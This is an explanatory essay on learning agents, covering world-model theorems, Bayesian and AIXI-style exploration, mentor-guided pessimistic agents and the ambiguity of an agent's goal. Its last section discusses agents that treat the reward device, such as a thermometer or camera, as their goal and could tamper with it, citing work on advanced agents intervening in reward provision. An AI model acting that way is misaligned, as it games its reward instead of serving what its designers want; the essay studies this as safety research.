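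Training is another way to learn beforehand. The designers could run the program in the right-switch house many times, adjust its weights to favour whatever earned points, and then freeze them. The frozen program might turn on the right switch every time. It would earn 10 points in that house and none in the other. If someone later swapped the wires in the right-switch house, the program would keep turning on the same switch and earn nothing there either. A fixed policy like this works only where the facts it relies on stay the same.

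If the program trains in both houses, however, always using the same switch averages 5 points and checking the first result averages 9.5, so a training process that favours higher scores will favour the policy that checks. Even if the designers then freeze the weights, the program will still find out which house it is in, because its actions also depend on its history. Cohen makes a related point on Hear This Idea. He says that a policy mutated at random until it earned a lot of reward would still have to reason on the fly about what it needs to accomplish. Designers could build in that ability explicitly or "stumble through policy space" until they found it.

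### Fifty plays of an unfamiliar game

In his main argument for learning during deployment, Cohen considers an agent that plays a series of video games, playing each one 50 times before moving on to the next. To perform above a certain level, he argues, the agent must use its first few plays of each game to form and test hypotheses about what earns reward in that game. It can then use the remaining plays to collect as much reward as possible.

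The heating program would be in this position if it moved to a new house every 50 rounds and each house were wired at random. A fixed sequence of actions would earn an average of at most 25 points per house, while a program that uses its first result to choose its later actions would average 49.5. After training in a million houses, the program could learn that there are only two possible wirings and that one round is enough to tell them apart, but not which wiring the next house will have.

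Earlier experience still makes learning faster. Cohen accepts that a player who knows how video games usually work may sometimes find one hypothesis far more plausible than the rest. His interviewer gives an example: a shiny, round, yellow object is probably a coin. The interviewer also suggests asking a person to play an unfamiliar game as the most successful agent they can imagine. They would naturally begin by testing what brings reward. This is some evidence that testing is a good strategy, but weak evidence of how a program very different from a person would test.

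Cohen concedes that a policy could probably do well at certain narrow tasks without reasoning explicitly, during the task, about what it should be doing. He thinks this is different for an AI that acts generally in the world, and for some economically useful tasks, because new things to learn keep coming up. The concession matters a good deal in practice because many programs that people pay for have narrow tasks, such as heating one house for twenty years. The argument is convincing for an agent that has to handle unfamiliar tasks as they arrive, which is close to what "advanced" means here.

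The two-house argument shows that an agent must respond to its percepts, but it is less convincing about what goes on inside the agent. The heating program can earn its 49.5 points per house with the rule "if the last round earned a point, repeat the action; otherwise, use the other switch". This rule responds to percepts as the argument requires, yet it contains no hypothesis about wiring, heaters or houses, so it takes a further argument to show that an agent needs a world-model.

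### When does competence require a world-model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), previously titled *General agents need world models*, presents a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals with several steps. The theorem links this broad competence to having an accurate model of the environment.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in and has at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and these probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other by some series of actions. A world-model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. In an earlier version of the room, a round with only the heater on ended warm with probability 0.8. An agent's estimate of that probability would be one entry in its model.

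The agent receives a goal and its own history, and returns a definite action. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be sequences, such as "warm the room, let it cool, then warm it again", or alternatives joined by "or". The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. It assumes nothing about the agent's design or training.

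Write P for the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ for the estimate that an observer can extract from the agent's policy. For any depth above 1, the error satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the heater, with P = 0.8, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals up to depth 101, the estimate is within about 0.06 of the true value. The bound is about as tight for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 if it can maintain that rate up to depth 1,001. So even an agent that usually fails needs an accurate model to maintain its failure rate over long sequences.

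To extract the estimate, the observer gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and sees which one it pursues. Both goals concern ten rounds in which the program turns on only the heater in a cold room. One goal is that at most r rounds end warm, and the other is that more than r do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes making each goal begin with a different action, so that the agent's first action reveals its choice.

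When r is 7, "more than seven" has a probability of 0.68 and "at most seven" has 0.32, so an agent that always picks the more likely goal chooses "more than seven". When r is 8, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, so it chooses "at most eight". From the switch at 8 out of 10, the observer can infer that the heater works about 80% of the time. If the heater worked only 60% of the time, the agent would switch at 6. Using more occasions gives a finer estimate. An agent with some failure rate may choose the less likely goal when the two probabilities are close, so the observer can only narrow the estimate to a range.

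The observer gets all the information from the policy, without having to enter the room or let the agent act in it, so the policy must already have contained that information. This also explains why the theorem doesn't apply to the rule of repeating whatever worked, because that rule serves one goal and an observer can't use it to compare others.

Cifuentes shows that much simpler choices are enough. The observer can ask whether the agent would rather aim for a warm room on all of r occasions or a cold one on all of s occasions. If the heater works with probability 0.8, the probability of seven warm results in a row is 0.21, that of eight is 0.17, and that of a single cold result is 0.2. An optimal agent would therefore choose seven warm results over one cold one, but one cold result over eight warm ones. Those two answers place the heater's reliability between 0.797 and 0.812. The proof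 assumes competence at far fewer goals than the original proof, and the error falls faster as depth increases.

The result requires planning more than one step ahead. *General agents contain world models* also proves that nobody can extract even partial bounds on the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. If the heating program's only goal is for the room to be warm next round, it only has to identify the setting most likely to warm it, and whether that setting works 80% or 95% of the time doesn't change its choice.

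Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behavior, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Good average performance was therefore enough for the method to work in this case. The environment was tiny, though, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform on an agent in a real house.

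### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The model also doesn't have to include rare events. If the boiler breaks down in one round out of a thousand, and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 and goals up to depth 101, the model's estimate of that probability could be off by almost 0.005, nearly five times the true value. The agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard without having learned that boilers break down.

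Requiring full observation is a bigger restriction, since the heating program receives only one thermometer's reading, not the full state of the room. Cifuentes extends the theorem to environments that the agent observes only partly, and to agents that choose actions at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. Above that rate, an agent could make every choice by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

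Cifuentes points out a strange consequence, that the extension holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. The test goals have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the states they refer to, and moving at random is an optimal strategy. Its only decision is which of the two goals to start on, and for that it needs to know the relevant probability and do some arithmetic. It might even achieve a goal without knowing that it had. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were defined by what the agent observes, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world, and that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. The extension is valid, but it relies on goals that few designers would give an agent.

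*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) has a result that fits the two houses better. It concerns agents that do well on average when betting on what they will observe after certain actions. Such an agent's memory must distinguish any two histories that call for different predictions, and an agent that confuses them will do worse than it could. The heating program, for example, must remember "left switch on, room warm" differently from "left switch on, room cold", because they lead to opposite predictions about the next round. The agent must also mostly choose the better side of a bet whose outcome is not close to a coin toss. To recover everything the agent can predict, an observer generally needs bets with different thresholds as well as fair bets.

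None of these results establishes when the agent acquired its model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies equally to an agent with the wiring diagram built in and one that worked out the wiring from its thermometer. The theorem shows that a generally competent agent has to *know* how its environment works. The two-house argument adds that if nobody could have known this beforehand, the agent has to learn it from its percepts. *General agents contain world models* similarly concludes that some learning during deployment will be necessary where designers can't feasibly learn a good model in advance, and that how fast the agent can interact with its environment will limit how fast it learns.

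### New goals and new environments

Richens and Everitt had earlier proved a similar result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They conclude that any agent that can keep performing well at a decision task under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, again regardless of its training or design. The later theorem holds the environment fixed and varies the goal.

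An agent needs more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals. Suppose a green lamp lights up whenever a room is warm. A program that learns that turning on the heater leads to a warm room and a lit lamp can plan for any goal involving either. It doesn't have to know whether the warmth lights the lamp or the lamp warms the room, because the two always change together. This changes when the bulb burns out. A program that has learned that the lamp depends on the warmth will carry on as before, while one that has the relation backwards will predict that the room will turn cold. *General agents contain world models* uses an abstract version of this example to show that new environments require strictly more knowledge. An agent that moves from house to house needs at least some of this causal knowledge to work out which parts of its experience still apply.

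Both results are stronger than the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people in control theory and elsewhere often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as orderly as possible has a deterministic policy. That policy could take the same action in every state, so by this standard a heating program that always turned on the left switch would count as a model of the house.

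### Is model-free learning a counterexample?

Many reinforcement-learning programs are *model-free*: they learn which actions earn reward without first learning an explicit model of what those actions lead to. The heating program could work this way by tracking the average points earned with each switch and using the switch with the higher average. The two-house argument still applies to such a program, because it still learns from its percepts.

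The theorem of Richens and colleagues can apply to model-free agents too, because it is about the information in an agent's policy, and "model-free" describes how the agent learned. If a model-free agent became competent at many goals with several steps, an observer could extract a model from it by the method above. Even the heating program's two averages are estimates of how likely each switch is to warm the room. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior could emerge without explicit representations of it. Researchers have since built model-free agents that can handle a wide range of tasks, and *General agents contain world models* cites growing evidence that model-free agents learn implicit models.

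A model-free program with one narrow goal can still do without a world-model, which is consistent with the theorem. The theorem alone doesn't support the paper's further claim that model-free methods lose a key motivation because agents can't avoid learning a model. Two training methods might need very different amounts of resources to put the same information into a policy, and the theorem doesn't establish which would need less.

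## How does an agent find out which actions serve its goal, and when does it experiment?

The standard theoretical model of a learning agent is the *Bayesian agent*. It keeps a set of world-models, gives each one a probability and revises the probabilities as percepts arrive. Practical programs only approximate this, but the model shows how much a percept should change the agent's plans and whether a test is worth running. A Bayesian agent can stop testing too soon. Researchers have designed agents that test more, and have proved that under fairly broad conditions some of these will keep testing until they destroy or cripple themselves.

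### How a Bayesian agent learns

The designers first choose the set of world-models and a *prior*, which is the probability of each model before the agent receives any percepts. Every prior probability must be above 0, because no evidence can raise a probability of 0. Aslanides also assumes that the true environment is in the set.

Suppose the heating program has two world-models, "the left switch warms the room" and "the right switch warms the room", and gives each a probability of 0.5. It presses one switch per round. Its thermometer is now unreliable and correctly shows warm or cold only 80% of the time. The program presses left and gets a warm reading, which had a probability of 0.8 if left warms the room and 0.2 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's probability by the probability that the model gave to the percept, then divides by the total so that the results add up to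 1:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

This new probability is the *posterior*, and the program starts the next round with it. A second warm reading after pressing left raises it again:

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

A cold second reading would have returned it to 0.5.

To choose an action, the agent averages over its models instead of picking the most probable one. If each warm reading earns a point, pressing left for a third time is worth 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76 points, and pressing right is worth about 0.24. For longer periods, the agent compares policies:

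V(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

The sum is over the world-models ν, where w(ν) is the current probability of model ν and V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of policy π if ν is true. A policy specifies what to do after every possible reading, so its value includes whatever the agent would gain by responding to what it learns. A Bayesian agent therefore needs no separate instruction to experiment.

Aslanides describes an alternative program that acts on the simplest model its percepts have not completely ruled out. This works badly with an unreliable thermometer. Every reading is possible under both models, so the program would stick with whichever model it counted as simpler, even after a hundred readings against it.

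Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason for using a weighted average. They consider a decision-maker that accepts or rejects bets on an unknown outcome. It accepts every bet that is sure to win and any combination of bets it would accept separately. It accepts one side of a bet exactly when it rejects the other. They prove that such a decision-maker acts as if it had a single set of probabilities and judged bets by their expected value. This supports having one prior but doesn't help the designers choose which one.

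### AIXI

AIXI's set of world-models contains every environment that a computer could simulate, and its prior favours the ones with short programs. Demski and Garrabrant give a version with a fixed planning horizon, which is easier to read in two parts:

aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The current round is k, and m is the last round the agent counts. In round i, the agent takes action aᵢ and receives a percept, which consists of an observation oᵢ and a reward rᵢ. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program q takes in actions and outputs percepts, so it serves as a world-model. It is ℓ(q) bits long and has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)).

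The sum W includes only programs that reproduce every percept received so far, followed by one possible continuation up to round m. Bayes' rule doesn't appear in the formula because the sum already excludes programs that don't match past percepts. If only two programs remain, with lengths of 20 and 23 bits, the shorter one has eight times the weight.

The rest of the formula works backwards from the end, as Hibbard's calculation did. Each Σ with square brackets sums over the possible percepts in one round, and each max picks the best action given everything before it. The first step is "arg max" instead of "max" because the agent needs the best action, not its value. The weights in W don't add up to 1, but dividing them all by the same total wouldn't change which action is best. Aslanides's version has no last round and multiplies each reward by a weight for delay.

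No computer can carry out this calculation. There are infinitely many programs to check, and some run forever without producing the next percept. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can identify every program that runs forever. A computer could keep finding programs that match the history and adding their weights, but it could not in general tell how much weight the unfinished programs would add. If two actions were nearly equal in value, it might never find out which was better. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI itself is uncomputable even though it considers only computable environments.

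*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that computable policies can still come arbitrarily close to AIXI's expected reward. One such policy looks up AIXI's actions in a table for a fixed number of rounds and then acts arbitrarily, because later rewards are discounted so heavily that they barely matter. This proves that such policies exist, but nobody has a way to fill in the table.

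### When is a test worth its cost?

Suppose the house has a stove and a boiler, and the program can use only one of them in each round. The stove always earns 0.6 points per round. The program has never tried the boiler. There is a 0.3 probability that the boiler earns 1 point every round; otherwise, it always earns nothing, and one trial is enough to find out which is true.

In the trial round, the program scores 0.3 points less on average, because the boiler's expected score is 0.3 and the stove's is 0.6. If the boiler works, which has probability 0.3, the program gains an extra 0.4 points in every later round, so each later round adds 0.12 to the expected value of the trial. Over n rounds, using only the stove is worth 0.6n. Trying the boiler first and going back to the stove if it fails is worth 0.3n + 0.7 × 0.6(n − 1), or 0.72n − 0.42.

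| Rounds left | Stove only | Try the boiler first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.78 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 71.58 |

Trying the boiler is worthwhile only when at least four rounds remain. The *value of information* is the extra reward an agent can expect from acting on what it learns. With ten rounds left, it is 9 × 0.12 = 1.08 points, well above the 0.3 points the program gives up by trying the boiler. If the trial is worth making at all, the program should make it immediately, because each round of delay loses 0.12 points. In a known environment, the program would already know whether the boiler works, so the value of information would be zero.

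Whether an agent experiments depends on its planning horizon, which may be much shorter than the time it will actually run. A heating program that looks only three rounds ahead will decline to try the boiler in every round for twenty years. Each decision is correct for the next three rounds, but if the boiler works, the program loses 0.4 points per round for all twenty years. If the designers use a discount factor instead of a fixed horizon, the trial is worthwhile when the factor is above about 0.71.

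Sunehag and Hutter describe the same problem in an agent that plays a thousand games of Pac-Man but plans only to the end of the current one. This does no harm if the agent knows the game, but in an unknown game it may keep a very poor policy because it never has a reason to try another. MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI, planned only to the end of each episode, partly because full planning takes so much computation. A discount factor of 0.99999 gives a horizon of about 100,000 rounds, and simulating that many before every action is infeasible. The program's designers added random moves to make it explore.

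A Bayesian agent may also test for a while and then stop. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, adapted here to heating. A stove gives a reward of 0.5 per round, and a radiator gives nothing until the supplier connects it, then 1 per round. The agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the supplier never connecting the radiator, 0.25 to its working from the start, and the remaining 0.25 to later connection dates. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing the radiator once at the start raises the expected average reward, weighted for delay, from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tests it in round 100 and it still doesn't work, the probability of "never" rises to about 0.99. Another test would then be worth at most 0.46, less than the certain 0.5 from the stove.

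If the supplier connects the radiator in round 101, the program will never find out. Its decision is still reasonable given its probabilities.

### Priors that prevent exploration forever

Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can keep a Bayesian agent from ever experimenting. Suppose the heating program assigns probability 0.5 to a world-model in which it will never earn another point if it ever uses anything but the stove, and the other 0.5 to its ordinary models. Trying the boiler is then worth at most 0.5 points per round in expectation, while the stove earns 0.6. As long as the program uses only the stove, the first model predicts the same percepts as the ordinary ones, so its probability stays at 0.5. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the possible loss lasts as long as the possible gain.

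They call this a *dogmatic prior*. They prove that for any computable policy and any positive threshold, there is a prior that gives every computable environment a positive probability and still makes AIXI follow that policy, as long as the expected reward stays above the threshold. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are finitely many actions and percepts, and the weights that discount rewards for delay have a finite sum.

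Another bad prior, the *indifference prior*, applies to an agent that counts rewards from only a fixed number of rounds. It makes the percepts in those rounds independent of the agent's actions, so every policy is equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, adds a third, the *Gödel prior*, which stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computation, from taking any actions.

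These results undermine several claims about AIXI. Bad priors refute the conjecture, recalled in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter also prove that with a suitable prior, even a policy of doing nothing gets nearly the highest score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure Υ. AIXI was once defended because no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy, because for any policy one can construct environments that reward it and penalize other policies.

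There are exceptions. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent that counts only the next reward can't be deterred by the threat of later losses. AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences with that horizon. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if its horizon grows without limit and it knows that its environment has a finite number of fully visible states, each of which it can always reach from any other. Even with a dogmatic prior, AIXI eventually predicts the rewards of its own policy correctly, though it doesn't learn what other policies would earn.

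These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the computers behind them unnatural. But nobody has found a good definition of "natural" that would exclude them. Requiring that the usual programs need only a few extra bits to run on the computer that defines the prior would not exclude a dogmatic prior with a threshold of one in a thousand, which needs only about ten extra bits. A dogmatic belief may also be true. In a house where touching the boiler would make it explode and destroy the computer, the program that never touches it does better than the one that tries it.

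### Optimistic agents

One way to make an agent explore more is to have it act on its most favourable hypothesis. Sunehag and Hutter's *optimistic agent* chooses, from the world-models that its percepts haven't contradicted, the combination of model and policy with the highest predicted reward. It follows that policy until a percept contradicts the model, then discards the model and chooses again.

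With ten rounds left, an optimistic heating program tries the boiler immediately, just as the Bayesian program does. But the optimistic program would also try the boiler if it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, or if only one round remained. Optimism works because the agent either gets the predicted reward, and no remaining model predicts a better one, or rules out a wrong model.

The simplest version of their theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic, that the agent has a finite list of world-models including the true one, and that the designers discount rewards by a constant factor γ. From some round onwards, the agent then does as well as anyone could from the position it has reached. They also limit how long this takes. With N models, the agent's expected future reward falls more than ε short of the best possible in at most

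(N − 1) · ln(1 / (ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ)

rounds. With a factor of 0.95 and a shortfall of more than 1 point, that is about 60 rounds for each wrong model. The number of models can be huge, but the agent can often reject many at once. If an environment consists of ten fixed yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible environments but only 20 "laws", two for each feature. The agent then has to contradict at most 10 laws instead of 1,023 environments, which reduces the limit from about 61,000 rounds to about 600.

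Another of their examples has six positions in a row. The agent starts at one end, where it earns nothing. It loses 1 point per round in each of the four middle positions, and at the far end it either gains or loses 1 point per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knew the far end was good would go there. A Bayesian agent that considers the two possibilities equally likely stays where it is, because the points it would lose by crossing outweigh what it expects to gain at the far end. The optimistic agent crosses and learns whether the far end is good.

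An optimistic agent leaves some options untested. If one option will earn between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the agent ignores the first, since even its best result is worse than the other's worst. Agents with phases of pure exploration may test the first option anyway because they know less about it. An optimistic agent would choose a third option with a range of 0.2 to 0.85 over both, because it could earn the most.

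Sunehag and Hutter justify optimism by relaxing one of their rules about bets, so that an optimistic decision-maker may accept either side of the same bet. Taking both sides together would guarantee a loss, but an agent makes its choices one at a time, and often it can learn the result only by betting. They also combine optimism with several Bayesian priors. The agent acts on whichever prior gives the highest expected reward, so its behavior depends less on the choice of any single prior. For this to work, every prior must give the true environment some weight, and after some point at least one must always give an expected reward at least as high as the best policy can actually achieve.

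Neither approach protects an agent against a *trap*, a situation from which it can never recover. In an example from Hutter's earlier work, one of two actions leads to the highest reward forever and the other to the lowest, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which, so no agent can guarantee a good result. The theorems therefore compare the agent only with the best result still possible. An agent that destroys itself in the first round satisfies them, because no policy could do better from then on. Sunehag and Hutter suggest ruling out any action that leads to disaster in some model before being optimistic about the rest, although in Hutter's example that would rule out both actions.

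### What happens to agents that explore enough?

Cohen and colleagues examine agents that eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Such an agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over all rounds so far shrinks to zero.

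Researchers have found agents of both kinds. One weakly optimal agent uses *Thompson sampling*. It picks a world-model at random according to the current probabilities, acts for a while as if that model were true, and then picks again. In the stove-and-boiler house, it would pick "the boiler works" 30% of the time until it had tried the boiler. In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed the strong property as impossible, citing an earlier theorem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presented an agent called Inq that has it, provided that its planning horizon is bounded. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more. Whether any agent with an unbounded horizon can have the strong property remained open.

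Cohen and colleagues prove that such thorough exploration is dangerous. They assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, and call this the "No Heaven" assumption. Under it, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or become permanently out of its reach. The agent will therefore either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. In the real world, losing that ability would usually mean losing many others, so they call it incapacitation. For weakly optimal agents, they prove only that the event either happens or stops being *regularly* within reach, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of all rounds.

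The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose the heating program has opened the boiler's safety valve a hundred times without getting any reward. There is still a computable environment that matches all its percepts so far, but in which the 101st attempt leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that is optimal in *every* computable environment must therefore eventually try again. The same argument applies to the next attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the computer, the chance of surviving 500 of them is less than 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the attempts continue.

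Much reinforcement-learning research assumes that an agent can reach any state from any other, and so does the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Under this assumption, the agent can recover from every mistake, so exploration can't do lasting damage. Cohen and colleagues think the assumption may have misled the field about how to explore safely in dangerous environments.

The theorem gives no date by which the damage happens, and it doesn't cover agents that merely explore a lot. A heating program whose designers excluded miracles from its world-models has no reason to keep opening the valve. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI either, because AIXI may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider sensible. The theorem is a good argument against requiring optimal behavior in every possible environment, but these limits make it misleading as a forecast about ordinary learning programs.

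### Agents that ask a mentor

Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to childhood, when parents try to ensure that a child who explores may break an arm but not a neck. Their agent, *Mentee*, has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose actions for it. Mentee never explores on its own. It asks the mentor to act whenever it expects to learn enough from the result, and otherwise does what looks best according to its world-models.

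They prove that the probability of asking shrinks to zero and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would. The proof assumes that Mentee's models include the true environment and the mentor's policy, that its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, and that its planning horizon is bounded. In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points every round from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked for help in about 7% of rounds and earned more than the mentor, Inq and two weakly optimal agents. However, Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it may still walk into a trap while pursuing a reward that its models wrongly predict.

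Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to remove that remaining danger. Their *pessimistic agent* ranks its world-models by posterior probability and selects them, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a set level β, such as 0.95. It then finds the lowest reward each policy would get in any of these models and chooses the policy for which that reward is highest.

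In the stove-and-boiler house, the two models have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so an agent with β at 0.95 considers both. In the worse model, trying the boiler only wastes a round. The agent therefore keeps using the stove even with a thousand rounds left, whereas the Bayesian agent would then try the boiler immediately.

To decide whether to ask its mentor, the pessimistic agent picks a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It asks when the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, or when that worst-case value is zero. Suppose the program is sure that the caretaker always uses the boiler. With probability 0.3 it picks "the boiler works", in which case the caretaker would earn 1 per round, while the program's worst-case value is 0.6. If the random amount is equally likely to fall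 anywhere between 0 and 2, it is below the difference of 0.4 with probability 0.2. The program therefore asks with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 per round. When it does, the caretaker turns on the boiler and the program learns whether it works.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. If the event does happen, it will probably be because the mentor chose the action that caused it. The designers don't have to know what the event is or how to describe it. It could be a fire, or interference with the thermometer if the history would reveal it.

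The proof uses much the same device as the dogmatic prior, which stopped the Bayesian agent from learning about a useful boiler. For any such event, the agent has a world-model that matches the true environment until the event happens and then never gives reward again. Nothing the agent perceives before the event can count against this model, so a high enough β keeps it among the models the agent considers. In the worst case, causing the event is then worth nothing, so the pessimistic agent does not, for example, start a fire.

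The probability that the guarantee holds is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true environment, and c is the ratio of the matching "no reward after the event" model's prior probability to w. If both c and w are 0.01, β has to be 0.999999 for the bound to reach 99%, and with β at 0.95 the bound guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control could make the effective w quite large.

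The theorem also assumes that the agent's models include every environment that a computer can simulate within certain limits of time and memory, that the true environment is one of them, and that a program can recognise the event within related limits. The agent's models of the mentor must include the mentor's actual policy. Rewards in the true environment must stay above some positive minimum, so the stove-and-boiler example would need a small reward for a cold room. Under these assumptions, the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, and the probability that it asks again shrinks to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes, and the agent is practical to run only with very simple sets of models.

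Because of this caution, the agent may never find improvements that its mentor never demonstrates. As β approaches 1, the agent becomes very likely to avoid any action that the mentor would never take, provided that a program can identify those actions within the limits. If the caretaker would never touch the boiler, the agent very likely won't either, even if the boiler works perfectly. But the agent can still do better than the mentor by choosing the mentor's better actions more often. If a caretaker tosses a coin each round between a setting that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5, the agent will in the long run choose the better setting more than half the time, however high its β.

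## What can an agent's percepts leave undecided about its goal?

With enough readings, the heating program can usually learn which switch runs the heater. But it may never learn from them whether the temperature of the room or the reading on the thermometer earns its points, because the two normally rise and fall together. An agent that learns its goal from percepts can therefore have a lot of evidence and still be unsure between goals that call for very different actions.

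### The room or the thermometer

The program receives a point whenever a line of code checks the thermometer and the reading is at least 20 degrees. Two hypotheses fit this. Under the *distal model*, the program gets a point when the room is warm, and under the *proximal model*, it gets one when the thermometer reads 20 or more. In general, goal-information in a distal model depends on the state of the world it is meant to report, while in a proximal model it depends on the physical device that delivers it. "Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means close to it.

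Suppose the program gives the distal model a probability of 0.9 and the proximal model 0.1, so the odds are 9 to 1. For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(h | distal) / P(h | proximal)

Here h is the history, and each P is the product of the probabilities a model gave to the percepts in every round. Both models include the same facts about the heater, the weather and the thermometer, so they give each percept the same probability as long as the thermometer works. If a warm reading with a point has a probability of 0.8 under one model, it has 0.8 under the other, so the round multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.8, or 1. After a thousand such rounds, the odds are still 9 to 1.

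The program does learn other things from those rounds. Suppose it started with a third hypothesis, that a point arrives whenever the left switch is on, and gave this a probability of 0.5, the distal model 0.45 and the proximal model 0.05. One round with the left switch on and no point refutes the third hypothesis. The other two rise to 0.9 and 0.1, but the odds between them stay at 9 to 1. An agent can therefore learn to predict its rewards very well without getting any closer to knowing which of these two models is right.

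To tell the two models apart, the program needs a round in which the thermometer misreads the room's temperature, and some evidence that it does. Suppose the program also receives readings from a second thermometer by the window, which have no effect on its points. One evening someone leaves a mug of tea against the first thermometer, which then reads 22 while the window thermometer reads 12, and the program gets a point. The proximal model predicted the point, while the distal model predicted none unless the window thermometer is faulty. If the program puts the chance of such a fault at 5%, the odds of the distal model over the proximal one fall from 9 to 1 to about 0.45 to 1. A second mug, with a different thermometer for comparison, would bring them down to about 1 to 44.

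No observation can refute the proximal model. A point would have to arrive while the thermometer read less than 20, which the code doesn't allow. If someone rewired the computer to bypass the thermometer, the agent could move to an even more proximal model, in which points depend on the signal in the wire. Every percept reaches the agent through some last device, so a model about that device fits any percept the agent receives.

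In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that receives information about its goal, and conclude that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If people send a large reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward was what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that". The agent needn't be mistaken about its environment, since designers who wanted a warm room may have built a system that rewards a high thermometer reading.

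### A perfect report, seen through a camera

In a thought experiment on Hear This Idea, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is never wrong, so ambiguity about the goal can't be blamed on a crude measure, as it could with the thermometer and the warm room. To give an agent this number as its reward, designers point a camera at the box, run a program that recognises the digits and send the result to the agent.

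Under the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. Under the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. There are other such models, including one in which the reward equals the number sent down the wire after the recognition program runs. All these numbers are equal in normal operation, and Cohen thinks we should call the models equally correct if nothing ever interrupts the channel. But if a sheet of paper with a different number comes between the box and the camera, the agent's reward is the number on the paper.

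So a better measure of what people want would not remove the ambiguity. This is also why Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", a common name for an agent exploiting a badly chosen reward. He thinks it implies that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully. The owners of a magic box have a perfect specification, but they still need a physical connection between the box and the computer.

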